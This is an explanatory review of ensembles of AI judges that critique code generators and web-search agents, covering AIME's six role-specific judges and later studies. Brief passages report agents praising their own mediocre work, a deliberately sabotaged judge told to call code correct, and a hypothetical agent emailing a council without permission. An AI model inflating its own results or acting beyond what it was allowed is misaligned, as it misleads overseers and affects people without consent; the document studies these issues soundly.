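# Ensembles of AI judges for agents that use tools and web search

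## Background: AI judges, critiques and systems with several components

A language-model judge is a large language model instructed to assess an AI system's work, which may be an answer, a piece of code, a research report or the full record of a long task. The judge reads the work alongside any other material the developer supplies, such as the original question, a list of criteria or a known correct answer. It returns a score, a preference between two candidates, or a written critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the basic case as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C the supplied material and ŷ the verdict. Such a judge can use only x, C and what the underlying model learned in training.

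Developers can also have several judges critique the same output, each on a different criterion, and return the critiques to the system so that it can revise. In 2024, researchers showed that this improves the code a single language model writes. Many AI systems now have additional components, such as search engines and other tools, and it is much less clear how well the method works for them.

AI judges came into wide use from 2023 because human raters are slow and expensive, and automatic metrics, which match an answer against a reference text, penalise harmless differences. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) noticed that exact matching gave lower scores to models from their own company, Cohere, because the models wrote dates the Canadian or British way. A language model can usually recognise that 4 July and July 4 are the same day.

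### What judges are for

To score a system, developers run it on a fixed set of tasks, have a judge mark each result, and average the marks. They then compare averages to see whether a new version beats the old one. The judge may mark an output by itself, check it against a reference answer, or pick the better of two. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends judges for open-ended work with more than one good answer, but warns that their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts.

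A judge can also choose which of several candidate outputs for the same task the user sees. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, sampled 16 answers to each question, had several judges approve or reject every answer, and kept the one with the most approvals. With Gemini 1.5 Flash answering 300 competition mathematics problems, this method reached 66% accuracy, compared with 59% for taking the most common of the 16 answers. With GPT-4o, taking the most common answer did slightly better, at 77.3% compared with 76.3%. Judges can't select a correct answer if none of the candidates is correct.

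Critiques offer a way past that ceiling. They go back to the system and change what it produces next.

### The improvement loop

*AIME* (Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which tried several judges on code, describes a four-step cycle. Suppose someone asks a model for an invitation to a street party on Saturday at three o'clock.

1. Produce. From the prompt x the model writes an output y. The invitation names the street and the day but leaves out the time.
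2. Evaluate. A judge reads x and y and writes an evaluation e: the tone is friendly, but guests cannot tell when to come.
3. Turn the evaluation into feedback. Another call to a model reads y and e and writes f, which states what to change: add "from 3 p.m." after the day and leave the rest alone.
4. Revise. The model receives y and f and writes a new version, which goes back to the judge.

Ideally, e would measure how far y falls short of the best possible answer, y*. For most tasks y* is unknown, so the judge's evaluation is used instead, and an error the judge misses may well remain after every round. The feedback step gives some protection. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model writing the feedback may detect errors itself and disregard a mistaken evaluation. This would also mean that a much better judge can yield only slightly better outputs.

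The split between evaluation and feedback comes from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024). Their *TextGrad* framework can improve either a particular answer, like the invitation, or a prompt that the system will reuse, such as standing instructions for writing invitations. A revised prompt has to help on requests that were not used to revise it.

Revision takes time and adds expense, and it does not suit every task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, gives two signs that it suits a task: a person's comments would demonstrably improve the output, and a language model can supply such comments. One of its examples is a complex search, where the judge decides whether the system should keep looking.

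An engineer at Anthropic described a full-scale version in March 2026. One agent built a web page, and a separate judge opened the live page in a browser, clicked through it, graded it on four criteria and wrote a critique. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. The engineer had separated the two jobs because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate judge was still too lenient at first, but making it sceptical proved far easier than making the builder self-critical. The engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. In related work on whole applications, when a stronger model became the builder, the judge was unnecessary for tasks that the model already handled reliably, but it still helped on harder parts. These are one developer's observations, with no controlled comparison of the judge's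 contribution, but they suggest that results from the weaker models of 2024 may not apply directly to current ones.

### Three ways of having more than one judge

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to ask the same judge several times and average its scores. A language model's output is partly random, so a judge may give an essay 6 out of 10 on one call and 8 on the next. If the random error in a single score has variance σ², the random error in the average of k independent scores has variance σ²/k. Averaging does not reduce errors that the judge makes every time.

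Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of averaging a judge's scores on 1,753 questions, each with one right answer among four candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The right answer scored highest on 71.7% of questions with one score per answer, and on 81.5% with the average of eight. Some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, which the researchers counted as errors and which fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. They also added a sentence to the judge's instructions naming the quality that mattered for the type of question. This raised the single-score result to 74.7% and the eight-score result to 83.6%, so a more specific criterion still helped after averaging had removed much of the noise.

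Another way is to use different models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Verga and colleagues popularised this in April 2024 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies, whose verdicts they combined by vote or average. The panel agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did alone, at less than a seventh of the cost. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because they made mistakes on the same items.

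Finally, developers can give each judge its own role, meaning a single criterion to assess. Patel et al. used one model, GPT-4o, in six roles: correctness, logic, syntax, readability, running time and redundancy. Developers separate the roles because a judge with six things to check may skim some of them. Anthropic's 2024 guide also advises that models generally do better when each consideration gets a separate call. Changing a judge's persona does not give it a separate role if it still repeats the same overall scoring task, and You et al. exclude such set-ups from their definition of collaboration.

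In practice, designers mix these methods. Lifshitz and colleagues varied the model, the aspect under examination and the checking strategy, so one judge might approve or reject a solution immediately while another checked it line by line. Mixing makes results harder to interpret. If six judges with six different roles beat one judge, the improvement may come from the roles or just from the extra calls. A fair test of the roles would compare those six judges with six that all have the same role.

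### Votes and joined critiques

A panel is a group of judges whose scores or verdicts are combined by voting or averaging. A critique ensemble is a group of judges whose critiques go back to the system together. The critiques are usually concatenated, which means they are placed one after another.

Lifshitz and colleagues give an example in which five judges voted on a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Three judges found the mistake, so the majority correctly rejected the solution by three to two. A fourth approved it without working through the steps. The fifth, which was assigned to check unit conversions, approved it because the problem had no units. If only the judge that checked the solution line by line had found the mistake, the vote would have been four to one in favour of the wrong solution. If the judges' critiques had been joined instead, that judge's objection would still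 have reached the model revising the solution.

The same property lets false objections through. A vote can suppress a fault that one judge invented, but concatenation passes it on with the real ones. The revising model then has to tell them apart, and may spoil something that was correct. Voting suits decisions, such as which candidate to keep, but is little help to a model that must repair its work.

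An early critique ensemble shows how critiques differ from votes. In *N-Critics*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) sent a model's answer to other language models, collected their comments, and had the first model try again. One question asked what Eva Herzigová had advertised with the slogan "Hello boys", and the model answered with her name. One critic responded that the answer should be a product, and another named the product, Wonderbra. The model then changed its answer to Wonderbra, a correction that two votes against its first answer would not have supplied.

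Across 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.2% to 78.0%. On HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one document, it rose from 41.8% to 43.1%. When the critics were smaller models, with 13 billion parameters, their comments either did not improve the answers to these factual questions or made them worse. Unlike Mousavi and colleagues, who gave different models much the same job, Patel and colleagues gave one model different jobs.

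### Agents, trajectories and compound systems

Anthropic's 2024 guide defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use, and a workflow as one in which a programmer has fixed the sequence in code. A tool call is a request, such as a search query, that the model writes in a set format. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. An agent typically repeats this many times before it answers. The trajectory is the complete record of the run: the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final answer.

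A compound system tackles a task with several interacting components. The term comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), where the components can include repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch relevant documents) and external tools. In a simple case, a model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and a model writes an answer from them. This is a compound system even if the steps are always the same, and it becomes an agent when the model decides whether to search again and what to search for.

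Zaharia and colleagues point out that systems with several components are hard to improve as a whole because the components have to work well together. For example, a query that works well with one search engine may work badly with another. Engineers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, but they can't do this calculation for a search engine or a code runner. Written feedback is attractive for these systems because it doesn't require that calculation.

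Trajectories also give judges more to assess. Outcome judging considers only the result of a run, normally the final answer, while process judging examines the steps that led to it. When an agent acts on the world, even the outcome takes care to establish. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A judge cannot confirm this from the agent's last message alone, and the full trajectory may not be enough either if no step checked the database.

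The distinction comes from research on mathematical reasoning. *trajectory-judge* (2026) recounts that feedback on each step trained better checkers of solutions than feedback on final answers did. Step-level feedback was also needed for sound reasoning, even where both kinds of feedback left a similar share of final answers wrong. Just as a model can reach the right number through a bad argument, an agent can state a correct fact but cite a page that does not support it.

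Process judging is much more demanding. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, covers trajectories that can run to hundreds of steps. For every step, the judge must identify which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step advanced or completed it. You et al. also warn that a judge limited to the material it is given may penalise valid approaches it does not know.

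### The question left open in 2024

Patel and colleagues found that their six role-specific judges caught more faulty code than one judge with all six criteria, and that revision using the judges' critiques generally led to more passed tests. They noted that their experiments covered only code generation and "AI systems comprising a single LLM-based agent". They suggested a compound system "with multiple elements such as a web search agent" as further work.

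Critiques are harder to direct and to check for a search agent than they were in the code experiments. There, one model wrote one program, so it was clear where each critique should go, and unit tests showed whether the revision had worked. When a search agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the query, the choice of pages, the reading of a page or the final write-up, and a critique of the answer alone may not reveal which. Identifying the faulty step is the problem of credit assignment. A search agent's report also seldom comes with anything like a unit test, so the judges would have to find faults that the researchers may have no quick way to confirm.

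## The original experiment: six judges of a code generator

Patel and colleagues' method, AIME (AI system optimization via Multiple LLM Evaluators), changes only the evaluation step of the improvement loop. In their experiment, they used GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, for every step of the loop.

N-Critics used several judges in such a loop a year before AIME, though without giving them separate roles. AIME nevertheless describes itself as the first to use several.

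### The procedure

The developer supplies a first prompt x₁, a number of rounds T, and descriptions of K roles, R₁ to R_K. In round t, the model writes an output yₜ from the current prompt xₜ. For each role k, a separate call reads xₜ, yₜ and Rₖ and writes a critique eₖ,ₜ, without seeing the other judges' critiques. The software joins the K critiques into one text, eₜ, and another call turns it into feedback, fₜ. The revision is the first step of the next round.

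In the code experiment, the next prompt contained the current program and the feedback on it, xₜ₊₁ = (yₜ, fₜ), and a standing instruction told the model to write a new version. A round therefore took eight model calls when there were six judges and three when there was one.

Three of the six roles concern whether the program works: correctness, logic errors and syntax errors. They overlap on purpose; a logic error, for example, also makes a program incorrect. The other three roles are readability, runtime and redundant code. All the judges received the same short instructions to be critical and very concise, propose no new code, and focus on the named role. The single judge used for comparison received the same text with all six roles listed together.

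Patel and colleagues also limited how much the judges could write. The single judge could use up to 3,600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and six judges could use 600 each. They set equal limits for the six to give the critiques equal weight, in line with a theorem in the same paper about mixtures of judges. The limits did not make the critiques equally long, because six judges separately following an instruction to be concise write more in total than one judge does. In the published examples, the single judge uses far fewer tokens than it is allowed and often writes only a sentence on each criterion, while several of the separate judges write a paragraph or a numbered list.

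The programming problems were LeetCodeHard, a set of 39 difficult exercises with an average of 2.2 unit tests each, and the first 20 problems of HumanEval, with an average of 4.4. A unit test runs the program on a known input and checks what it returns. For each problem, both methods started with the same program and revised it over ten rounds. In the main experiment, the judges knew nothing about the tests and could not run the code, so they had to find errors by reading it.

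### Errors caught, and errors imagined

One LeetCodeHard problem asks for the shortest time in which someone can cross a grid whose cells can only be entered after certain times. The generator's program failed every test. Neither the single judge nor the separate correctness judge found anything wrong with it, but the logic judge noticed that it mishandled the time needed to enter a new cell. When the program was revised using the joined critiques, it passed all the tests. The revision based on the single judge's critique again failed them all.

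To measure how often judges detected errors, Patel and colleagues took every round in which the program failed at least one test. They counted an error as detected if the critique contained any phrase from a fixed list, such as "has a logical error". This is a form of recall, the share of faulty programs that a judge flags.

On LeetCodeHard, the six judges flagged 90% to 92% of failing programs, while the single judge flagged 29% to 38%. The ranges cover five settings of the judges' temperature, which controls how much their wording varies from call to call. On HumanEval, the six judges flagged 49% to 76%, and the single judge flagged 4% to 20%. The "62% higher" detection rate in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between 91.9% and 29.5%, the rates on LeetCodeHard at one temperature.

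These are large gaps, but the count covers only failing programs. A judge that wrote "has a logical error" about every program would score 100%. The researchers did not measure the false-alarm rate (the share of correct programs that each method flags), so they could not rule out this kind of indiscriminate flagging. Using six judges also gives the ensemble six chances to use a listed phrase.

The phrases are a crude guide. The list includes "flaw", "incorrect" and even "appears to be mostly correct", and searching for them does not show whether the judge identified the fault that made the test fail. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might have given a better estimate for the single judge.

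One of their examples contains a false objection. The task is to find the smallest number of cells someone must visit to get from one corner of a grid to the other. The logic judge wrote that the program "has a logical error" because it returned 1 for a grid with a single cell. According to the judge, the answer should be 0 because no movement was needed. But the answer to the problem, as Doocs' *2617. Minimum Number of Visited Cells in a Grid* reproduces it, is the number of cells visited, not moves. The solution in CodeHarborHub's *Minimum Number of Visited Cells in a Grid* starts its count at 1, so it also returns 1 for a single cell. The correctness judge in the same ensemble had written that the program handled this case properly. The model writing the feedback received both statements. If the program failed a test for some other reason, the mistaken objection would have counted as a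 detection.

The comparison is also less even after the first round, because each method had revised its own programs and the two were no longer judging the same ones. A problem that a method never solved could add a failing program in every round, so a few unsolved problems may strongly affect the detection rate.

Patel and colleagues also sabotaged the judging by instructing the correctness judge to say that the code worked no matter what, and telling the single judge to do the same whenever it discussed correctness. They measured how much of its original detection rate each method kept. On LeetCodeHard the six judges scored 16% higher on this measure, and on HumanEval the two methods were about equal. Using separate judges has a clear advantage in this test because five of the six never see the bad instruction. But the measure has the same problem as the detection rate, since judges that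 object to everything would also appear very robust.

### How much the code improved

Better detection is useful only if it improves the programs. Patel and colleagues measured program quality by the success rate (the share of all unit tests passed) and the completion rate (the share of problems whose program passes every test).

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the improvement. In the abstract, the success rate is up to 16% higher than with a single judge. In the results section, the gains are up to 13% for success and 18% for completion. That section does not specify the baseline, which may instead be the first program without any revision, or a loop in which one call does both the judging and the feedback. The detailed results in the appendix show smaller gains over the single judge, at most 6.7 percentage points for success (90.4% compared with 83.7%) and about 8.5 for completion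 (81.2% compared with 72.7%). Even as relative increases, these are only 8% and 12%.

The appendix figures are the ones to rely on. Across the five temperatures, success with six judges was 3.3 to 6.7 points higher on LeetCodeHard and 0.4 to 3.0 points higher on HumanEval. Completion on LeetCodeHard was also higher at every temperature, but on HumanEval it was higher at three, equal at one and lower at one.

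The gain from using six judges instead of one is modest when counted in programs. At temperature 1, the success rate on LeetCodeHard was 89.3% with six judges and 83.7% with one, a gap of about five tests out of roughly 90. Over three runs of the 39 problems, six judges led to 97 complete solutions out of 117, and one judge led to 89. On HumanEval, the totals were 57 and 55 out of 60. The results consistently favor six judges, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the runs reuse the same problems and so give little evidence of how the gain would vary on others. LeetCodeHard has only about two tests per problem, so some programs that passed may have been wrong.

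The choice of which version to score is a more serious problem. Patel and colleagues scored the best program from the revision rounds, and they chose it using the same unit tests that produced the score. Both methods had this advantage, but it may have helped the six judges more. Judges that object in nearly every round keep the program changing, and ten varied attempts are more likely to include a success than ten near copies. If a revision breaks a working program, the score does not fall, because the earlier version still counts. Writing ten fresh programs without critiques and keeping the best would have been a useful control, but the published comparisons do not include it.

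The code also improved far less than detection did. This may be partly because the feedback step can catch errors itself. False alarms could also contribute, since a wrong objection raises the detection rate without improving the program.

### Which roles made the difference

Patel and colleagues repeated the LeetCodeHard experiment with different sets of roles, dividing 3,600 tokens among the judges each time. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three runs at temperature 1. With only one role, the two methods are identical.

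| Roles | Success: one judge | Success: separate judges | Completion: one judge | Completion: separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 83.7 | 89.3 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| Correctness, logic, syntax | 87.8 | 88.9 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| Readability, runtime, redundancy | 80.7 | 77.4 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Logic only | 85.9 | same | 77.8 | same |
| Correctness only | 85.6 | same | 75.2 | same |
| Syntax only | 83.7 | same | – | – |
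| Readability only | 79.3 | same | 70.0 | same |

The published completion rate for syntax alone is 5.21%, presumably a misprint for 75.21%, since those programs passed 83.7% of the tests. In one other combination that included logic, the separate judges led by 1.5 points in success and 0.9 in completion.

Separate judges had a clear advantage with all six roles. When the judges considered only correctness, logic and syntax, that advantage nearly disappeared, and the single judge was slightly ahead on completion. Adding readability, runtime and redundancy lowered the single judge's success rate by about four points, while the separate judges stayed at about 89%. So in this experiment, separating the judges helped mostly by keeping any one judge from having too many criteria. A developer who only wants code that passes its tests could get almost the same result from one judge that considers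 only correctness, logic and syntax.

Some developers need all six criteria, and separate judges look like the better choice for them. But the experiment did not measure whether the code became more readable or less redundant, so the only evidence for including judges of those qualities is that they did not harm the test results.

The third row of the table shows that separate judges can do worse than a single judge, depending on their roles. With only readability, runtime and redundancy to consider, they did worse on both measures. Their success rate was about 12 points lower than with all six roles, while the single judge's was three points lower. This may be because judges with no responsibility for correctness fill the feedback with requests that do not help the program pass. Such requests can also conflict. In the grid-crossing example, the readability judge praised the program's comments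 as helpful, while the redundancy judge suggested cutting most of them.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether the different roles mattered or only the extra calls. They first gave every judge the correctness role and found that detection rose as the number of judges went from one to three to six. They then found that six judges in different roles did better than six correctness judges on detection, success and completion. The detection gain follows partly from the setup, because judges looking for more kinds of fault have more to object to. The gains in success and completion are better evidence that the roles helped.

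The experiment does not show that six is the right number of judges. In a different task, making text less toxic, Mousavi and colleagues found that improvement levelled off beyond four critics.

### When the judges knew the test results

In an appendix, Patel and colleagues told the judges which unit tests had passed and which had failed, information the judges would often lack in practice. In one version they also explained each failure, for example by giving the wrong value the program had returned.

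With test results and explanations, the single judge with all six roles reached 88.2% success and the separate judges 90.0%. The gap between them shrank to 1.9 points, from 5.6 without test information. The change was even greater for the three judges assigned to readability, runtime and redundancy, whose success rate rose from 77.4% to 89.3%, about the same as six judges had achieved by reading alone. Knowing that a program had returned the wrong value apparently made up for having no judge assigned to look for such errors.

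Test results without explanations helped less. The single judge with all six roles reached 85.2%, and the separate judges reached 90.4%. These results came from the same tests that produced the final scores, so the figures may overstate how much such information would improve a program's behaviour on new inputs. Still, they suggest that splitting the criteria among judges helps most when the judges see only the text, and that good evidence about what went wrong can replace much of that benefit.

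### What a search agent would lack

In these exercises, the judge sees the problem statement and a short program, which together contain nearly everything that determines whether the program is right. A search agent's report depends on web pages, and judges that see only the report cannot tell whether it represents those pages accurately, however many roles the ensemble includes.

The experiment used unit tests to provide the final score, to determine which rounds counted towards the detection rate, and to pick the best version for each method. Researchers testing a search agent can do something similar for questions with a short known answer. For an open-ended report, they would need another way to choose the best version. If they used the same judges, the judges would be marking the results of their own advice.

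When revising, the code generator received its program and a list of changes, and could leave the rest alone. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes a research system that receives its previous report and feedback, but repeats the whole cycle of planning and searching and rewrites the report from scratch each time. A correct passage that no judge criticised could disappear, and ten rounds would mean ten complete investigations. Scoring only the best of ten rounds, as Patel and colleagues did, would hide such losses.

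### Later work

No published study appears to have tested AIME on a web-search agent. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for improving compound systems, lists language models as the only type of component AIME has handled. No one seems to have independently repeated the original code experiment either, though several later studies examine parts of the method.

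*When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) is the closest to AIME in structure. Darshan and Divekar extended TextGrad, the framework Patel and colleagues built AIME on, to four criteria at once. They wanted to improve the instructions for a judge that scores news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In one arrangement, as in AIME, the system wrote a separate critique for each criterion, and a single call then turned all the critiques into feedback. In another, each criterion also had its own feedback call.

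Another model rated how closely each piece of feedback focused on one criterion. The average was 9.0 out of 10 with separate feedback calls and 3.7 when one call handled all four criteria. The score also dropped when a stronger model wrote the feedback. Part of the drop comes from the scale, which reserves the top score for feedback about exactly one criterion, so even a detailed list of four good changes would lose marks. But Darshan and Divekar raise the real possibility that specific critiques in AIME turn into general advice when one model combines them.

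Separate feedback did not solve the problem in their experiment. When one final call rewrote the instructions for all four criteria, the scores' correlation with human ratings rose by at most 0.007. Improving each criterion in a completely separate run raised the correlation by 0.031. These weak results do not contradict those of Patel and colleagues, because revising instructions for reuse on new summaries is harder than repairing one program.

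Other work on code suggests that the choice and training of the judge can matter a great deal. *A-ProS* (2026) compared three models, one at a time, as critics of programs written by GPT-5. The best critic was DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, and it beat a model that specialised in code. With DeepSeek-R1 as critic, the number of problems solved rose from 39 to 90 after three rounds of revision. AIME used GPT-4o in every role, so it could not show whether a better judge would have helped more than additional judges.

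*ExecuCritic* (2026) trained a critic together with the model that wrote the code. This beat training the coder alone by an average of 3.4 points on six sets of programming problems. Reviewers created only by prompting did worse than the trained coder without a critic, and *ExecuCritic* concludes that dividing the work into roles is not enough by itself. It used one critic, so it did not directly test an ensemble.

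A less favourable result comes from software engineering, although it concerns scores instead of revision. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested two methods that use several agents as judges, along with three recent models, on code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of short Java programs. Neither method agreed with human raters consistently better than the older single judges from the original studies. Raters often disagree about qualities such as readability, and adding judges can't settle a question that has no single right answer.

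*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) describes the system most similar to AIME for an agent that uses tools. The agent explores a collection of software files and explains how the software works, without changing anything. In one experiment, a panel of judges reads the trajectory so far at every turn and reports to another component, the coach, which can let the agent continue, add a hint to the next tool result, or reject the agent's attempt to finish. Unlike in AIME, not all of the critiques reach the agent, and they arrive while it is still working. Zhuo and Liu present the coaching results as evidence of limits to what outside intervention can change.

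Researchers who add critiques to a search agent's loop have tended to use a single critic. The critic in *CAFE* (2026) reads a research agent's trajectory and is instructed to focus on the most important correction for the next step, which is almost the opposite of joining six critiques. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a critic can advise an agent while it searches for passages to answer multi-step questions. The agent is instructed to check that advice against the evidence it has retrieved, a safeguard that the code generator in AIME did not have.

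## What there is to judge when a system searches the web

A judge of code reads a problem and a program, but a judge of a search agent may need the answer, the trajectory, the text of web pages, and the state of any system the agent could change, such as a mailbox.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a search agent to three actions. It can search, which returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short extracts called snippets; fetch the full text of one page; or stop and answer. Even an agent this simple can make mistakes in each action.

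### A wrong answer in six steps

The following run is invented. A user asks what a street-stall permit costs this year in the town of Larkford. The right answer is £55 a day.

1. The agent decides to search, and writes the query "Larkford street stall permit cost".
2. The search engine returns ten results. The first is a guide for traders on the council's website, with the snippet "permits cost £40 a day". The third is the council's current list of charges.
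3. The agent opens the guide, which gives the price as £40. A line at the foot of the page limits that price to permits issued before March 2024.
4. To check the price, the agent searches for "Larkford stall permit £40". A local blog repeats the figure.
5. The agent notes that two sources agree, and stops.
6. It writes "A street-stall permit in Larkford costs £40 a day", with a link to the guide.

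The answer is fluent and specific and has an official source, so a judge that sees only the answer has no reason to object. A judge that opens the guide to look for the price will find it there and approve. A judge can discover the mistake only by noticing the line at the foot of the page or comparing the guide with the list of charges.

Several of the agent's decisions contributed to the error. It left the year out of its first query, chose the guide over the list of charges, and then overlooked the expiry date. Its second query included the price in doubt, which made the search more likely to return pages with the same error.

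### Where faults can enter

The table lists the faults in the Larkford run and others a search agent could commit. The suggested roles are based on the evidence a judge needs to check for each fault, and they have not been tested.

| Where the fault enters | What the judge must see | Does it show in the final answer? | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search at all | Question and trajectory | Rarely, since an answer from memory can look researched | Need for search |
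| The query | Trajectory, with the results of each query | No | Query quality |
| The choice of source | Result lists, and each page's publisher and date | Partly, if the answer links to its sources | Source quality |
| The reading of the page | Full page text and the agent's notes or answer | No | Faithful reading |
| Citation support | Answer and text of the cited pages | Only if a citation is missing | Citation support |
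| The decision to stop | Question and trajectory | Sometimes, as a gap | Completeness |
| Side effects | Log of actions, and system state before and after | Only if the agent reports them | Side effects |

Reading and citation support are separate because an agent can understand a page correctly and then cite it for the wrong sentence. The Larkford agent misread its page by ignoring the date, but its citation does support its sentence.

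Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, measured how often the early stages cause errors. They gave ten agents 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia, each answerable from a single government page. The agents decided whether to search. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of the questions, and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all.

For each wrong answer, the researchers reran the model with search turned off and the right page supplied. If the model still failed, they blamed its understanding of the page. If it succeeded, they examined the original trajectory. On average, the agent had not searched in 34.5% of failures, and in 37.6% it had searched without retrieving the right page. In most of the rest, it had retrieved the page and still answered wrongly. The 37.6% may overstate bad searching, because it would also include cases where an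 agent found the same fact at a different address and misread it.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, found a very different pattern in 1,243 failed runs on harder research questions. Annotators assigned each run one root cause. They attributed only 22.8% of the failures to the agent never looking in the right place. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling early on one that fitted only some of the clues. Another 19.1% failed because the agent accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question. In a quarter of the failed runs, the right answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

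The two studies probably disagree partly because of how much the agents could search. Liu and colleagues allowed three rounds of searching and ten pages. Among the eight agents that Liang and colleagues compared, those that made more tool calls had a smaller share of failures from not looking (a correlation of −0.88). Liang and colleagues also kept only runs where the decisive error could be identified from the record, which may have excluded some where the necessary page never appeared. A developer's choice of judge roles therefore depends first on how the particular agent fails. An agent that rarely searches needs a judge of its decisions about when to search, while one that already opens dozens of pages may gain more from a judge of how it reads them.

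Two agents with the same tools can also fail in different ways. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify runs on 100 questions from XBench-DeepSearch, a set of multi-step search tasks. It labeled 75 of GPT-5-mini's runs as stopping too early, but only one of MiroThinker-30B's. GPT-5 found no fault in 19 of the GPT-5-mini runs, but 41 reached the correct answer, so at least 22 of the runs it marked as faulty were correct. Some of those faults were presumably harmless, and others may have been false alarms.

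*SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that stopped searching too early. The agent had to find mutations in a particular gene associated with protein deposits in the brain. When the first page of results contained no direct match, it concluded that no such evidence existed. A judge reading the trajectory could see that one failed query was weak support for that conclusion, but a judge reading only the final answer might assume the search had been thorough.

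The Larkford guide shows that choosing a source involves more than preferring official websites. The judge of source quality also needs the date of each page and the period the question asks about, because a newer page isn't always better. *LifeSearch* (2026) describes agents that used current figures when the question specified an earlier cutoff date.

Citation support matters most in long reports, where an agent may fill a required section from memory. Yu and colleagues compared two research systems on 100 reports each. GPT-5 found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support in 80 of one system's reports and 25 of the other's. The systems used different underlying models, so it is unclear whether the model or the surrounding software caused the difference.

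Most of the six code-generation roles have a counterpart in web search. Logic carries over most directly, because a judge can still check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence and meets every condition in the question. Correctness is still worth judging, but the judge needs outside evidence to settle it. Readability applies to the finished report. Runtime now means how many searches the agent made, and redundancy means how many of them repeated earlier ones.

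For a search agent, the equivalent of syntax is the format of tool calls, which ordinary software can check. Yu and colleagues examined 4,666 steps that MiroThinker-30B took on difficult browsing questions and counted 135 calls that were malformed or named a nonexistent tool. Another 434 misused a real tool, for example by entering a page's address into the search engine. None of the original roles covered source quality, citation support or side effects, because the code generator consulted no sources and changed nothing outside its own program.

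### Searching too much

A judge that scores completeness will tend to favor more searching, which can make a system worse. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search when further searching brings little or no gain in correctness. They count a response as correct if it accurately answers an answerable question, or declines to give a direct answer to a question that has none.

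Half of their 1,188 questions were answerable. The others concerned unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out necessary context, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" meant the country or the US state. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models rightly declined to answer the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

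The researchers measured cost in tokens per correct response:

(g + 0.25x + 500s) / c

Here g is the number of tokens the model generated, x the number it read, s the number of searches and c the number of correct responses, all totalled over the questions. The weights reflect typical prices. On average, this cost doubled with search, from 382 to 765. When the researchers raised the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, but its ability to recognise unanswerable questions kept declining.

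A likely reason is that web pages seldom state that a question has no answer. When all the relevant material a model retrieved indicated that the question was unanswerable, models declined to answer at least 89% of the time. When all of it seemed to support an answer, they declined less than 20% of the time. The researchers grouped questions by what the models retrieved, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

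Over-searching is hard to judge from a single trajectory, which doesn't show what the agent would have answered had it stopped earlier. A judge can still flag repeated queries, or an agent that keeps looking for the winner of a future election. Its critique may conflict with the completeness judge's, so the system needs a way to choose between them. Some evidence suggests that instructions can help. In one test, telling six models that declining was a valid response raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%.

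### Changes outside the answer

Suppose the Larkford agent could also send email, and it wrote to the council's licensing office to confirm the price when the user had only asked a question. Even if the council replied with the right figure, the agent would have contacted someone without permission, and its answer might not mention the email.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by their effects. Pure tools only calculate, read tools retrieve information without changing anything, write tools make correctable changes, and destructive tools make permanent ones. Searching and fetching pages are normally read operations, so a judge of side effects has little to assess until the agent can also send messages, fill in forms or edit records.

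*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. A check of the goal alone would find the reply and pass the run, so the benchmark also checks for changes the agent made without permission. Ordinary software does this from the log of tool calls, with no language-model judge.

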